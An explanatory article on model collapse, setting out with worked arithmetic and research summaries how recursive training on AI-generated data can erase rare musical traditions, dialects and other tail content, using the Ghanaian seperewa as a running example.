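# Loss of rare cultural content when AI models train on AI-generated data

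## What rare cultural content is and how it could be lost

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images and music from very large collections of existing work, much of it copied from the web. People have posted a great deal of AI output online since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the collections that companies use to train new models now contain the output of older ones. Theory and small experiments suggest that repeatedly training models on AI output makes them lose uncommon material before common material. This raises the worry that minor musical genres, dialects, small languages and odd styles might disappear from AI models, then from the public record, and perhaps eventually from use.

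### One song tradition, from recording to corpus and back

The seperewa is a harp-lute with six or eight strings that accompanies songs in the Akan languages of Ghana. European guitars helped displace it, and by the mid-twentieth century it had nearly disappeared. In the early 1960s the composer Ephraim Amu made the earliest known field recordings of the tradition. Walls, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Pitch Content in Traditional Ghanaian Seperewa Songs*, analyzed 71 of these songs with pitch-tracking software. The sung scales differed from piano tuning by about 14 hundredths of a semitone on average, and the third note of the scale tended to fall between a piano's major and minor thirds. A model would have to learn such details to reproduce the style accurately.

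Suppose a company now wants to train a music model. It needs a *training corpus*, the collection of texts, images or recordings from which a model learns. Walls and colleagues released only a few songs as audio, out of respect for indigenous ownership of the archive, so the company's software finds only those and whatever later players have put online. These recordings join an enormous amount of pop and rock in the corpus. The companies behind the best-known music models do not publish their corpora, but research datasets give some idea of the proportions. *Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) surveyed 152 papers that present music datasets, containing over a million hours of audio in total. About 86% of the hours came from the Global North, and the rest came from South Asia, the Middle East, Central Asia, Oceania, Latin America and Africa.

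Someone then asks the finished model for a seperewa song. We can only guess what they would get, because Walls and colleagues did not test any generative model, but there is evidence from other regional styles. *Bias beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) used four commercial services to generate 73,000 tracks from style descriptions of real artists from 79 countries, and measured how much the tracks differed from real recordings. Music from Sub-Saharan Africa was among the worst matches. Mehta and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch, in which a request for an Indian raga may yield a Western pop melody played on a sitar.

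The user uploads the track, and such uploads are not always labeled honestly. In January 2026 the North Carolina folk singer Murphy Campbell found AI-generated covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). An imitation album also appeared under the name of the English folk singer Emily Portman, as the BBC reported in *Fans loved her new album. The thing was, she hadn't released one*. Someone collecting recordings by artist would mistake both for the singers' own work. The next company's corpus may therefore mix the few old seperewa recordings with newer "seperewa" tracks in piano tuning, and the next model learns from both.

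### Distribution, tail and generation

A *distribution* is how often each kind of item occurs in a corpus or in a model's output. Its *tail* consists of the rare items. Irish traditional music has such a tail. Musicians record the tunes they play on the website The Session, where *The Rest is Silence* (2025) counts 4,272 different reels among 104,131 entries. Of these reels, 1,192 occur only once. They make up more than a quarter of the reels but little more than 1% of the entries, so the tail looks negligible when measured by entries rather than by tunes.

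The tail also includes tunes that are missing from the data. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once or twice, and the same method works for tunes. The number of missing reels is estimated as the square of the number that occur once, divided by twice the number that occur twice (558). That gives roughly 1,270 reels that nobody has entered. By this estimate, the site covers 77% of the reels in the repertoire but only 53% of the mazurkas.

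*Synthetic data* is model output used to train another model, whether on purpose or because nobody removed it. In *recursive training*, each model in a series learns partly or wholly from the output of earlier ones, and each round is called a *generation*. In practice, companies' models learn from one another's output as well as their own, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little work exists on the long-term effects.

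### Early and late collapse

The worry became known as *model collapse* after a 2023 preprint, *The curse of recursion*, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, and reached a wide audience through a paper in *Nature* in July 2024. That paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has far less variety. The main cause is chance. A finite sample of output can miss a rare item altogether, and the next model then has no example of it to learn from.

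For rare culture, the early stage of model collapse matters more than the late stage, when the output turns to gibberish, though popular accounts tend to dwell on the late stage. The early stage is also much harder to notice. A music model that has lost a song form found once in a hundred thousand recordings will sound as good as before to nearly everyone. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect the cultural harm to come in the middle generations, while the output is still fluent enough to influence people. They concede that the literature uses "model collapse" for several things, including a decline in the benefit of extra training data. The meaning relevant to culture is the loss of rare material from the tail of the data distribution.

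The tail contains typing errors, garbled files and spam as well as rare culture. Jarvis and colleagues discuss a similar objection, based on laboratory experiments on how languages change as learners pass them on. Repeated transmission makes a language more regular and easier to learn, so models might likewise lose mostly mistakes. But the same experiments can also end with a language that expresses less. A shrinking tail is therefore a reason to check what was in it, but doesn't by itself show that rare culture was lost.

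### Why an item is rare in a corpus

Some cultural content is rare because few people make it. This was true of the seperewa around 1950, and it is true of the eshuva, sung prayers of the Huachipaire people of Peru, which have about a dozen known singers.

Rare cultural content is often made by many people, but little of it exists in digital form, or at least in the databases that collectors use. Mehta and colleagues compared regional populations with the number of recordings listed in MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia. Europe had 14,433 recordings for 0.75 billion people, while East Asia had 662 for 1.66 billion. These figures reflect who fills in the database as much as who records, since Europeans surely do not make twenty times as much music as East Asians. Wealth alone does not determine which music is rare either. In tests by Solak and colleagues, K-pop and southern hip hop, regional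 styles with plenty of easily found audio, did nearly as well as mainstream genres, while Australian pub rock did badly.

Rare material can also be online but left out by the people who collect training data. The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, removed every sample that contained any of some 400 "bad words". Jarvis and colleagues point out that this also removes writing in which marginalised groups reclaim such words. They fear that software for screening out AI text will have a similar effect, since it may mistake unusual human language for a machine's. The withheld seperewa audio is another example of omission, although withholding it protects the tradition's owners.

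Cultural content can be rare for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Digitising archives does not stop a word filter from removing text, and a song form with only twelve singers needs something other than a less strict filter.

Rarity in a corpus is poor evidence of rarity in life. Akan speakers make up nearly half the population of Ghana. South Asia has about two billion people, but its music and that of five other regions together make up only a seventh of the research audio. Jarvis and colleagues note that a community may dominate one dataset and barely appear in another. Rarity also depends on the unit being counted. Turkish and Swahili build long words out of smaller parts, so many ordinary word forms appear rarely, however many people use the language.

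### Four kinds of loss

**A model can stop producing a style unprompted.** Suppose an early version of a model is asked a thousand times for "a song", with no further instruction, and returns a handful in some minor style. If a later version returns none, the style has disappeared from the model's default output. The theory of model collapse describes this loss most directly because it deals with models sampled without guidance, but people seldom use models that way. Jarvis and colleagues note that users usually tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so its output is unlikely to collapse in the same way.

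**A model can no longer produce the style on request.** This is more serious, since even a user who knows the style and names it cannot get it. Solak and colleagues examined the six regional genres with the worst scores. For five of them, the service Mureka generated music closer to real pop and rock than to real recordings of the requested genre. Suno's opera and its ghazals, a sung form of poetry, were closer to pop. But these were 2025 versions, each measured once, and a model may fail at ghazals because it never learned them. To show a loss, researchers would have to compare successive generations of a model and find that an ability had disappeared.

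**The style's share or count in public data falls.** The two can change independently. If people upload many AI tracks to a platform, the share of human-made ghazals falls even if every old recording is still available. The count falls when copies disappear. Samantha Shokin's recording of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" disappeared from YouTube after a copyright claim by Media Nov Records, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026). The company later withdrew the claim and YouTube restored the recording. An AI business caused this brief loss, but the loss did not depend on training a model.

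**People stop making it.** People almost stopped playing the seperewa for reasons unrelated to computers. Recordings survived in an archive, which shows that data can survive even when the practice nearly disappears. The eshuva are in danger because young people are losing interest and families are moving away. Any claim that AI caused a decline must first account for causes like these. Mehta and colleagues warn that skewed datasets could lead to the disappearance of many genres, but they counted hours of audio and research papers, not musicians.

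### The chain of claims

For recursive training to destroy a piece of rare culture, all of the following would have to be true.

1. The material is in present corpora, in small amounts. If it never got in, later training has nothing to remove.
2. Models return it less often than it occurs in the corpus, or return it in altered form.
3. Large amounts of AI output reach public sites, and the makers of new corpora take it in without telling it apart from human work.
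4. This output displaces the older human-made material instead of joining it.
5. The cycle runs for enough generations for the rare item to drop out, and nobody puts it back.
6. Musicians, writers and audiences rely on models, or on platforms full of AI output, so heavily that what is missing there goes out of use.

The claim about displacement is the most disputed of these. Shumailov and colleagues' mathematical results apply to a series of models, each trained only on the output of the one before. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in Communications of the ACM that in practice AI text mixes with human text and adds to it, which slows the damage. Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper with Shumailov, said in the same article that collapse is important to consider but not an imminent disaster.

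Jarvis and colleagues reply that such reassurances about model collapse depend on a large stock of human data, which many communities lack. They single out an estimate by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing any collapse. That may hold for English, but the margin is smaller for a style with a few hundred recordings. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses a simple case in which the time a word takes to vanish is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

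Much less is known about whether any of this affects people. Koyejo thought that losing the tails of the data distribution could erase minorities from models, and added that the question "has not been well studied". His colleague Diyi Yang said this was partly because large developers are secretive about how they train their models.

Culture could also narrow without models training on model output. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this technical loop from a social one, in which people take up machine-made phrases and forms and pass on the ones they choose to keep. A songwriter who borrows from a model's output this year is already part of the social loop, even if no later model trains on the song.

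## Why rare items disappear first

An imaginary company trains a music model on 10,000 songs. The model generates 10,000 new songs, the company discards the old ones, and the next model trains only on the new ones. In this regime, called *replacement*, each generation's synthetic data replace all earlier data. Real companies are unlikely to do anything this extreme, but the arithmetic is easy and shows why rare songs disappear before common ones even when the model has no flaws.

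Assume for now that the model reproduces proportions perfectly. If 3% of its training songs are polkas, each song it generates has a 3% chance of being a polka.

### The chance of missing an item

Suppose a genre makes up a share p of the model's output. The probability that one generated song falls outside the genre is 1 − p, so the probability that n independent songs all fall outside it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is approximately e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718 and np is the expected number of songs in the genre. If a genre has 5 songs out of 10,000, its share is 0.05%, and the probability that the next corpus of 10,000 songs contains none from it is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The probability is about 37% for a genre with one song and negligible for a genre with 50.

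If a genre is missing from the training data, a model that copies proportions perfectly gives it a probability of zero, so no later corpus contains the genre unless someone adds a human recording of it. Shumailov and colleagues described the defects of model collapse as irreversible, which is true in this simple case.

Suppose a perfect model replaced all the reel entries on the Irish tune site The Session with the same number of generated ones. In the first generation, about 440 of the 1,192 reels that occur once and about 75 of the 558 that occur twice would disappear, while every common reel would remain.

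### Ten generations of a small genre

The risk of losing a genre grows over generations because its number of songs changes at random from one corpus to the next. A genre with 5 songs may have 3 in the next corpus, and 3 songs are easier to miss than 5. Each new song can be modeled as the offspring of one old song picked at random. An old song has one offspring on average, but 37% of old songs have none. Other songs' lines of descendants end later, and by the tenth generation 84% of all lines have ended. A genre that started with 5 songs disappears only if all five lines end, which by then has a probability of about 42% (0.84 to the fifth power). For a genre that started with 50 songs, the probability is about 0.02%.

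*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* gives the general formula. A rare item that starts with c copies has disappeared by generation k with probability close to exp(−c·gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and each later value is gₖ = 1 − exp(−gₖ₋₁). The tenth value is about 0.172. For the company's corpus of 10,000 songs the formula gives these chances of losing a genre:

| Songs at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone within 10 | Gone within 100 |
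|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.02% | 38% |
| 500 | practically 0 | practically 0 | under 0.01% |

In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) treat the generations as continuous time and get a simpler approximation, exp(−2c/k), for the probability that a genre starting with c songs is gone after k generations. That probability reaches 50% after about 2.9 generations per starting song, or about 14 generations for a genre with 5 songs and 144 for one with 50.

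They also asked when a whole collection loses its first item. In simulations with 100 items and a million draws per generation, the first loss came after 46 generations on average, as their theory predicted. They then trained a small neural network on sequences with 30 possible states and repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions. Over 100 runs, the first state vanished after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of the results closely matched the theory. In this network at least, random sampling was enough to explain when the first loss occurred.

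These formulas use the number of copies of an item, not the size of the corpus. A genre with a share of 0.05% has 5 songs in a corpus of 10,000 and 5,000 songs in a corpus of ten million. With 5,000 songs, it has a 50% chance of lasting about 14,000 generations. Large corpora therefore protect nearly everything from this kind of chance loss. The exceptions are items with only a few examples, and there will always be some, because doubling a corpus usually also adds new items that occur once.

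### Drift: constant averages, shrinking variety

On average, this process does not shrink rare genres. If the company ran the experiment thousands of times, the genre with 5 songs would still average 5 songs after ten generations. It would have no songs left in 42% of the runs and an average of nearly nine in the rest.

Population geneticists call this process *genetic drift*. In their standard model, Wright–Fisher, each generation is a random sample of the genes in the one before, and no variant has an advantage. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that replacement follows the Wright–Fisher model exactly when the generator draws words independently according to their frequency. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) makes the same comparison, and Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares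 the loss to rare surnames dying out in small villages.

One result from a century of research on drift is that, if nothing counteracts it, a single item eventually replaces all the others, and each item's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share. The genre with 5 songs out of 10,000 therefore has a 0.05% chance of taking over the whole corpus and a 99.95% chance of eventually dying out. Even a genre with 60% of the songs has a 40% chance of dying out, though common genres take much longer to disappear.

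Variety, by contrast, falls steadily. Variety here means the chance that two songs drawn at random, with replacement, from a corpus of n songs belong to different genres. With probability 1/n, both draws pick the same song, so the genres match. Otherwise, they pick two songs that the previous model generated independently, and these differ in genre as often as two random draws from the previous corpus did. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variety by (1 − 1/n).

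For 10,000 songs this is a very slow decline, about 0.1% in ten generations. In that time, a corpus with a hundred genres of 5 songs each would lose about 42 of those genres. Measures of overall variety depend mostly on common items, so they can barely change while many of the rare items disappear.

Drift also removes rare items regardless of their value. In a trial run, Riis planted unusual spellings in Jane Austen's novels and then repeatedly replaced the text with generated text. Both the planted spellings and Austen's own rare words became scarcer.

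Replacing only part of the corpus each time, with text drawn from a model of the current corpus, slows the losses but does not change an item's final odds of survival. Riis tested this on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle. After 12 generations, 47% of the original vocabulary was left when all the text was replaced each time, compared with 86% when a quarter was replaced.

### How long total collapse takes

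In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a simple language model that predicts the next word from the words before it, the *context*, using the frequencies in its training data. Each generation trains on n examples from the previous one. They prove that replacement always eventually leads to *total collapse*, where the model always produces the same word after a given context.

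Their measure is the expected sum of the squared shares, which equals 1 minus the variety defined above. If it starts at S₀, then after m generations it is

Sₘ = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ(1 − S₀).

The average number of generations until total collapse lies between 1 + (n − 1)(1 − S₀)/(1 − 1/s) and 1 + n(n − 1)(1 − S₀), where s is the number of different items at the start. If the company's n = 10,000 songs belong to s = 100 genres and the starting variety, 1 − S₀, is 0.9, total collapse takes between about 9,000 and 90 million generations on average. In the simulations by Seddik and colleagues, the actual time was close to the lower bound, which is still too long to be a practical concern.

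But n is the number of examples for one context, which Seddik and colleagues note may be small even when the corpus is large. A corpus may contain billions of words of English but only 20 examples of what follows a certain phrase in a small language. With 20 examples and the same starting variety, the bounds are roughly 20 and 340 generations. Seddik and colleagues also treat training only on the last model's output as the worst case, and keeping some human-made data in the training set changes the result.

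### Four sources of error

So far, the only problem has been *sampling error*, the chance variation in which songs appear in a finite sample. On average it neither raises nor lowers a song's share, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Real models also have other errors, and some of these consistently reduce the share of rare material.

A model may have *limited capacity*, meaning that it cannot represent the original distribution however much data it gets. For example, a music model that rounds every pitch to the nearest piano key would lose the seperewa singers' third in the first generation, because that note falls between two keys. Seddik and colleagues left such limits out of their analysis to isolate sampling error.

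*Learning error* arises when a model has the capacity to represent a pattern but doesn't learn it during training. Training usually reduces the average error over the whole corpus, and five songs contribute very little to an average over 10,000. Gilestro cites several findings that networks learn rare knowledge last and forget it first.

Capacity and learning error together can make a network lose variety faster or slower than drift alone predicts. Gilestro measured this departure from drift in small trained networks. Networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image-generating network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. But a network that spreads probability to new items can keep every item in its output and still get the proportions wrong, so counting the surviving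 items would overstate how well it preserves the original content.

*Sharpening* is any step that makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. Developers and users often do it on purpose, usually with a setting called *temperature*, because a model makes fewer odd mistakes when it produces its likelier outputs. At a temperature of 0.8, the software raises each probability to the power of 1.25 (1/0.8) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

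Suppose the same sharpening applied to whole styles, with a major style making up 95% of the songs and a minor style 5%. Raising these shares to the power 1.25 gives about 0.938 and 0.0236, which leaves the minor style with about 2.5% after rescaling. If each new model learns the latest shares and the company sharpens again, the minor style falls to about 1.0% in the second generation and 0.3% in the third. In the company's corpus, it would shrink from 500 songs to about 246, then 99, then 32, and its expected count would be below one by the sixth generation. Without sharpening, a style with 500 songs has practically no chance of disappearing that soon.

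A large corpus helps protect rare items from drift, because that risk depends on how many copies an item has. It does not protect them from sharpening, whose effect depends on an item's share relative to the alternatives. A minor style with 5% of ten million songs shrinks to 0.3% just as quickly as one with 5% of 10,000. Sharpening has no effect on twenty styles with 5% each, because all are equally common. A small tradition is therefore most at risk when it competes directly with a much larger one.

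### Why temperature is not a setting for styles

The effect on a real genre is harder to predict than the toy example suggests. A model produces text or sound in small pieces called *tokens*, one after another, and temperature rescales the probabilities at each token. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that rescaling token by token differs from sharpening the probabilities of complete outputs, because it doesn't account for how likely each token's continuations are.

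*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a numerical example of the difference, in which one possible opening token leads to several uncertain continuations. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers leaves 21.3% of the total probability on answers with this opening, while sampling each token at the corresponding temperature of 0.5 leaves 30.8%. By the same logic, sharpening the probabilities of complete songs would especially reduce the share of a style whose songs vary a lot, because each particular song in it is improbable.

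Temperature affects a style differently depending on where in the output the style is determined. If the first token decides between a pop song and a ghazal, that choice follows the toy example exactly. If the user has already asked for a ghazal, temperature can't change the share of ghazals, but it can make them more alike. If the style emerges from thousands of small choices of pitch and timing, each now slightly biased towards the more common option, the song may end up far from the tradition. The toy example shows how quickly a repeated bias can compound, but it can't be used to predict what will happen to any particular genre.

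### Recursive training as a random walk

Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat chance and bias together in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. Suppose each model estimates a single number from its training songs, such as the average tempo of a genre. The estimate is slightly off, so the model generates songs around the wrong tempo, and the next model learns from those songs. Over the generations, the estimate takes a *random walk*, a series of random steps. The sample size affects how large the steps are, and the estimation method determines whether they tend in a particular direction.

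In the simplest case, where the individual values have a variance of 1, the variance of the estimate is the sum of 1/n over all generations so far. With a constant n, this sum grows without limit, so the estimate eventually drifts beyond any given distance from the truth. Xu and colleagues prove for a broad class of unbiased methods that increasing the sample size in proportion to t¹⁺ˢ prevents this, where t is the generation number and s is any number above zero, because the sum then stays finite. Growth in proportion to t itself is slightly too slow, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. If the exponent is 1.1, the tenth sample must be about 13 times as large as the first, and the hundredth about 160 times.

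The same condition applies to the variety of the company's songs. Each generation multiplies the expected variety by (1 − 1/n), where n is that generation's sample size, and the product of these factors stays above zero exactly when the sum of 1/n is finite. But larger samples later can't bring back a genre that the first sample missed.

Bias can make the requirement stricter. If the bias shrinks as fast as 1/n, the same growth suffices. If it shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, the samples must grow faster than t², so the hundredth sample must be more than 10,000 times as large as the first. If the bias stays the same however large the sample is, no amount of growth prevents collapse. Sharpening at a constant temperature seems to be this last kind of bias, since generating more songs doesn't reduce it.

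Bias matters so much because errors in the same direction add up, while errors in random directions partly cancel. Xu and colleagues compared two methods with equally large errors in each generation, one of which was consistently biased in the same direction. Their settings imply that after 100 generations, the unbiased estimate is typically about 1 unit from the true value in each dimension, and the biased estimate about 7.

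They also warn against judging collapse by averages. In another experiment, each generation estimated the spread of a bell curve from 100 samples. After 500 generations, over 70% of 10,000 runs had lost at least 95% of the original variance. In a few runs, the variance had instead grown to more than 10,000 times the original, and these runs dominated the average error. Developers train only one line of models, so the typical run matters more to them than the average across runs.

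These theorems describe what happens after infinitely many generations. But after ten generations of 10,000 samples each, the variance of an unbiased estimate is only a thousandth of the variance among the songs. For the near future, whether the process has a constant bias matters more than whether it meets the growth condition.

### What independent draws and fixed categories leave out

Users usually ask a model for a genre of song by name instead of taking whatever it produces. If people keep requesting ghazals and posting the results, the number of ghazals in the next training corpus depends on demand, and the formulas for losing a whole genre no longer apply.

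The same arithmetic applies within the genre. Suppose each generation contributes 50 ghazals, all generated from the previous 50. Their variety shrinks by a fiftieth each time, or about 18% over ten generations. With only 5 ghazals per generation, the loss is 89%. The genre's name survives, but it covers fewer and fewer kinds of song. Prompting also protects only what users know how to ask for, and few will request a particular tuning or a local way of ornamenting a line.

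The draws may also not be independent, because people often generate several versions of a song and upload them all. A corpus with many near-copies is more likely to lose rare genres than its size suggests. If the company's 10,000 songs arrived in batches of ten near-copies, they would amount to only 1,000 separate draws. A genre with a 0.05% share would then have a 61% chance of being missing from the next corpus, instead of 0.7%.

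People also choose which outputs to post. Riis analyzes filters between the model and the public record, and finds that text loses its longer-range structure if the filter favours what is already typical, while a filter that rewards quality or novelty can preserve that structure indefinitely. A few enthusiasts who post only good seperewa imitations could in principle keep the style in the data despite drift, whereas a platform that promotes whatever resembles current hits would have an effect like sharpening.

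How much loss is measured depends on how people choose to group the songs. Ten genres with 5 songs each can also count as one regional tradition with 50. Within ten generations, the tradition has only a 0.02% chance of disappearing, but about four of its ten genres will be gone. Anyone who reports that a tradition has survived in a model's output should therefore say how finely they divided it.

Finally, models recombine the parts of songs and sentences, so a lost phrase can reappear if its words survive elsewhere. In practice, though, combinations seem to be lost more easily than their parts. Riis fitted a simple generator, which picks each word based on the previous two, to the works of Doyle, Austen and Charles Darwin. After 12 generations of full replacement, 41 to 47% of the distinct words remained, but only about 17 to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When the generator had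 no record of a two-word context, it fell back on a shorter one. This kept the text going but made it more generic, because many different phrases share the shorter context.

Recombination is also limited by what the surviving parts contain. A model might reconstruct a lost song form by combining a rhythm that survives in one genre with a verse pattern from another. It has much less material to use when the missing feature, such as the seperewa singers' third, occurred nowhere else in the corpus.

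## What changes when human-made data are kept

The imaginary company deleted its whole song collection after every round of training. On the web, by contrast, new AI output sits beside older human work, and the large developers already have copies of what was online before ChatGPT. This was Koyejo's objection, the main one to the alarming results on model collapse. Researchers call it *accumulation* when synthetic data are added to the earlier data without replacing any.

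### Training with and without the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement and accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection as large as the original. Under replacement, the next model started from scratch and learned only from the newest collection. Under accumulation, it learned from the original stories plus every synthetic collection so far.

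*Test loss* is higher when a model gives a lower probability to stories held back from training. The smallest model had a test loss of 1.82 after training on the original stories. The fourth model in the series had a loss of 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation, and the tenth had a loss of 2.91 under replacement. The gap was much wider when the models generated stories at a temperature of 0.3, which sharpens their output toward likely words. The fourth model's loss was then 5.82 under replacement and 1.75 under accumulation.

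Accumulation also gives later models more text, which might explain its advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore tested a version of replacement in which the synthetic collection grew just as fast. The fourth model still got worse, with a loss of 2.18, so keeping the original stories mattered. The small improvement over the first model under accumulation is less impressive, because later models also trained for more steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the experiment's "real" data, TinyStories, at a kindergarten reading level, so the collection had little rare material to lose.

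The same team repeated the comparison with a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight rounds, the model's loss stayed roughly constant when data accumulated, but when data were replaced, it jumped in the first synthetic round and then rose little further.

Their experiment with faces is the most relevant to rare culture. They trained a series of image models on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face images. Under replacement, the models ended up generating variations of a single face. Under accumulation, the error grew much more slowly and the faces still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared. When the researchers gave this model a real photograph to encode and reconstruct, it reproduced glasses and hats accurately. The model could still depict these things but had stopped producing them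 unprompted, even though its training data still included all the original photographs. This observation seems to be based on looking at sample images, so it doesn't measure the rate of loss.

### Why the average error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use linear regression to explain the benefit of accumulating data. In linear regression, a model fits a straight-line relation between inputs and a noisy output. Each fitted model generates new outputs for the same inputs, with new random noise, and the next model learns from them. Let E be the error of the first model, which is trained only on real data.

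Under replacement, every round adds an independent error of the same size, so the nth model has an error of nE. Under accumulation, the ith collection makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fit only 1/i as far, which contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The nth model's error is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

and this never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E. If synthetic data replace everything but each new collection is larger than the last, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i², and the error grows slowly without limit.

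| Models in the series | Replacement | Replacement with growing collections | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

So even under accumulation the later models never match the first one, but they stop getting worse.

This proof assumes that errors are unbiased, unlike those from sharpening, and that every round reuses the same inputs. Both assumptions matter for rare culture. With the same inputs, it is as if each generation of music models received a complete list of song titles and only had to fill in the tempos. A rare song might get the wrong tempo, but it could not drop off the list.

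### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Four concern average performance on real data: a catastrophic rise in error, any rise at all, error that grows without limit, and a change in how much extra data helps. The other four concern the model's output. Its variety may shrink, whole groups of items may vanish or blur together, the tail of rare items may disappear, or the model may produce things that never occur in the real data.

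The same result can therefore count as collapse for one team and not for another. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The experimenters called the increase collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

A proof of one kind of collapse may also be no evidence of another. Shumailov and colleagues studied a bell curve that is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, and proved that its distance from the original grows without limit. The curve's tails vanish in this example, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the average drifts away from its original value, which would happen whatever the tails did.

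They then list the conditions they consider realistic for leading developers: computing power and corpora keep growing (Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 and 15 trillion for Llama 3), data quality improves, old data remain available, and the human-made share of the total falls. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or endless rise in average error. They consider the deletion of all earlier data, an assumption behind most of the alarming results, highly unrealistic.

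Their forecast for the tail is quite different: "Real tail data and modes will be lost," though they do not know how much or how fast. They add that the harm often falls on particular subgroups. They also knew of no work on whether accumulating data affects the loss of variety or of tails. The best-known rebuttal of model collapse therefore leaves the loss of tails unresolved, and that is the part that matters most for rare culture.

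### How an average can hide a lost style

If the average error on the test material is at most B, the error on a style that makes up a share p of that material can still be as high as B/p. For a style with a 0.1% share, that is a thousand times B.

Average test loss barely reflects how well a model handles such a rare style. If a model's loss on the style rose from 2 to 10, meaning the model could barely predict it, the average loss would rise by only 0.008. In the experiment with children's stories, accumulation lowered the average by roughly nine times that amount, so a model could improve by as much as those did while losing the style completely.

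Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring *tail risk*, the average error on rare items alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem puts no useful limit on tail risk for a style this small.

### Missing tails and the value of more data

Damage to the tail eventually affects average performance, because large corpora are useful partly for the rare items they contain. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, analyze this effect in a very simple model that answers correctly about every item it has seen and wrongly about all others. The frequency of the i-th most common item follows a power law, proportional to i^(−β), where β is a constant above 1. With human data, the error falls steadily as the corpus grows and takes in rarer items. Developers call this regular relation between data and error a *scaling law*.

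Now suppose the training data come from a generator that never produces items beyond rank k. After T examples, the error is of the order of

T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

More data shrink the first term but not the second. With β = 1.5 and a cut at rank 1,000, about 2.4% of real questions are about items that never appear in the generator's output. Adding synthetic data therefore cannot bring the error much below 2.4%.

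A little human data ends this plateau. If a share π of the examples is human, the error starts to fall again once T reaches the order of k^β/π, and from then on it depends on πT, the number of human examples. With 2% human data, the plateau in this case lasts until roughly 1.6 million examples, and training on 100 million mixed examples gives about the same error as training on 2 million human ones. Dohmatob and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on text generated by earlier versions, and found that mixing in a random 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. These results are consistent with the case for accumulation, but they also imply that the model learns the tail only as fast as human examples of it are added.

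Their advice on buying extra human data is less encouraging for the rarest material, because the human data have to start almost exactly where the synthetic data stop. If the synthetic data stop at rank 1,000, adding human data from about rank 1,030 onwards restores the scaling law, but starting at rank 2,000 leaves a gap and the plateau remains. They call such deep-tail data worthless, judging by average error, but a model may have no other source for a song tradition at rank 50,000.

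### Does one percent of synthetic data matter?

In a later paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and other colleagues found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger corpora from helping. They again used linear regression. For a model with d parameters, n training examples, noise of variance σ² and a synthetic share p₂, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p₂²c²,

where c² measures how far the relation in the synthetic data departs from the real one. More data reduce the first term. The second stays as it is unless the synthetic share falls.

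How much this matters depends on the synthetic share and the number of examples per parameter. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 1% of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, which equals the ordinary error only at 10,000 examples per parameter. If half the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.25, and the two are equal at four examples per parameter. The claim about 1% is correct in the limit, but a developer might never notice the effect.

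The result also depends on c² staying constant as the corpus grows. That is reasonable if the mismatch is permanent, as when a generator tunes every seperewa third to the piano. If the generator's errors are only due to chance, c² is about σ²d/n₀ after one generation, where n₀ is the number of examples the generator learned from. Both c² and the supposed floor then shrink as generators get more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume errors of this second kind, so both teams can be right. For rare styles, sharpening and limited capacity are reasons to expect at least some permanent mismatch.

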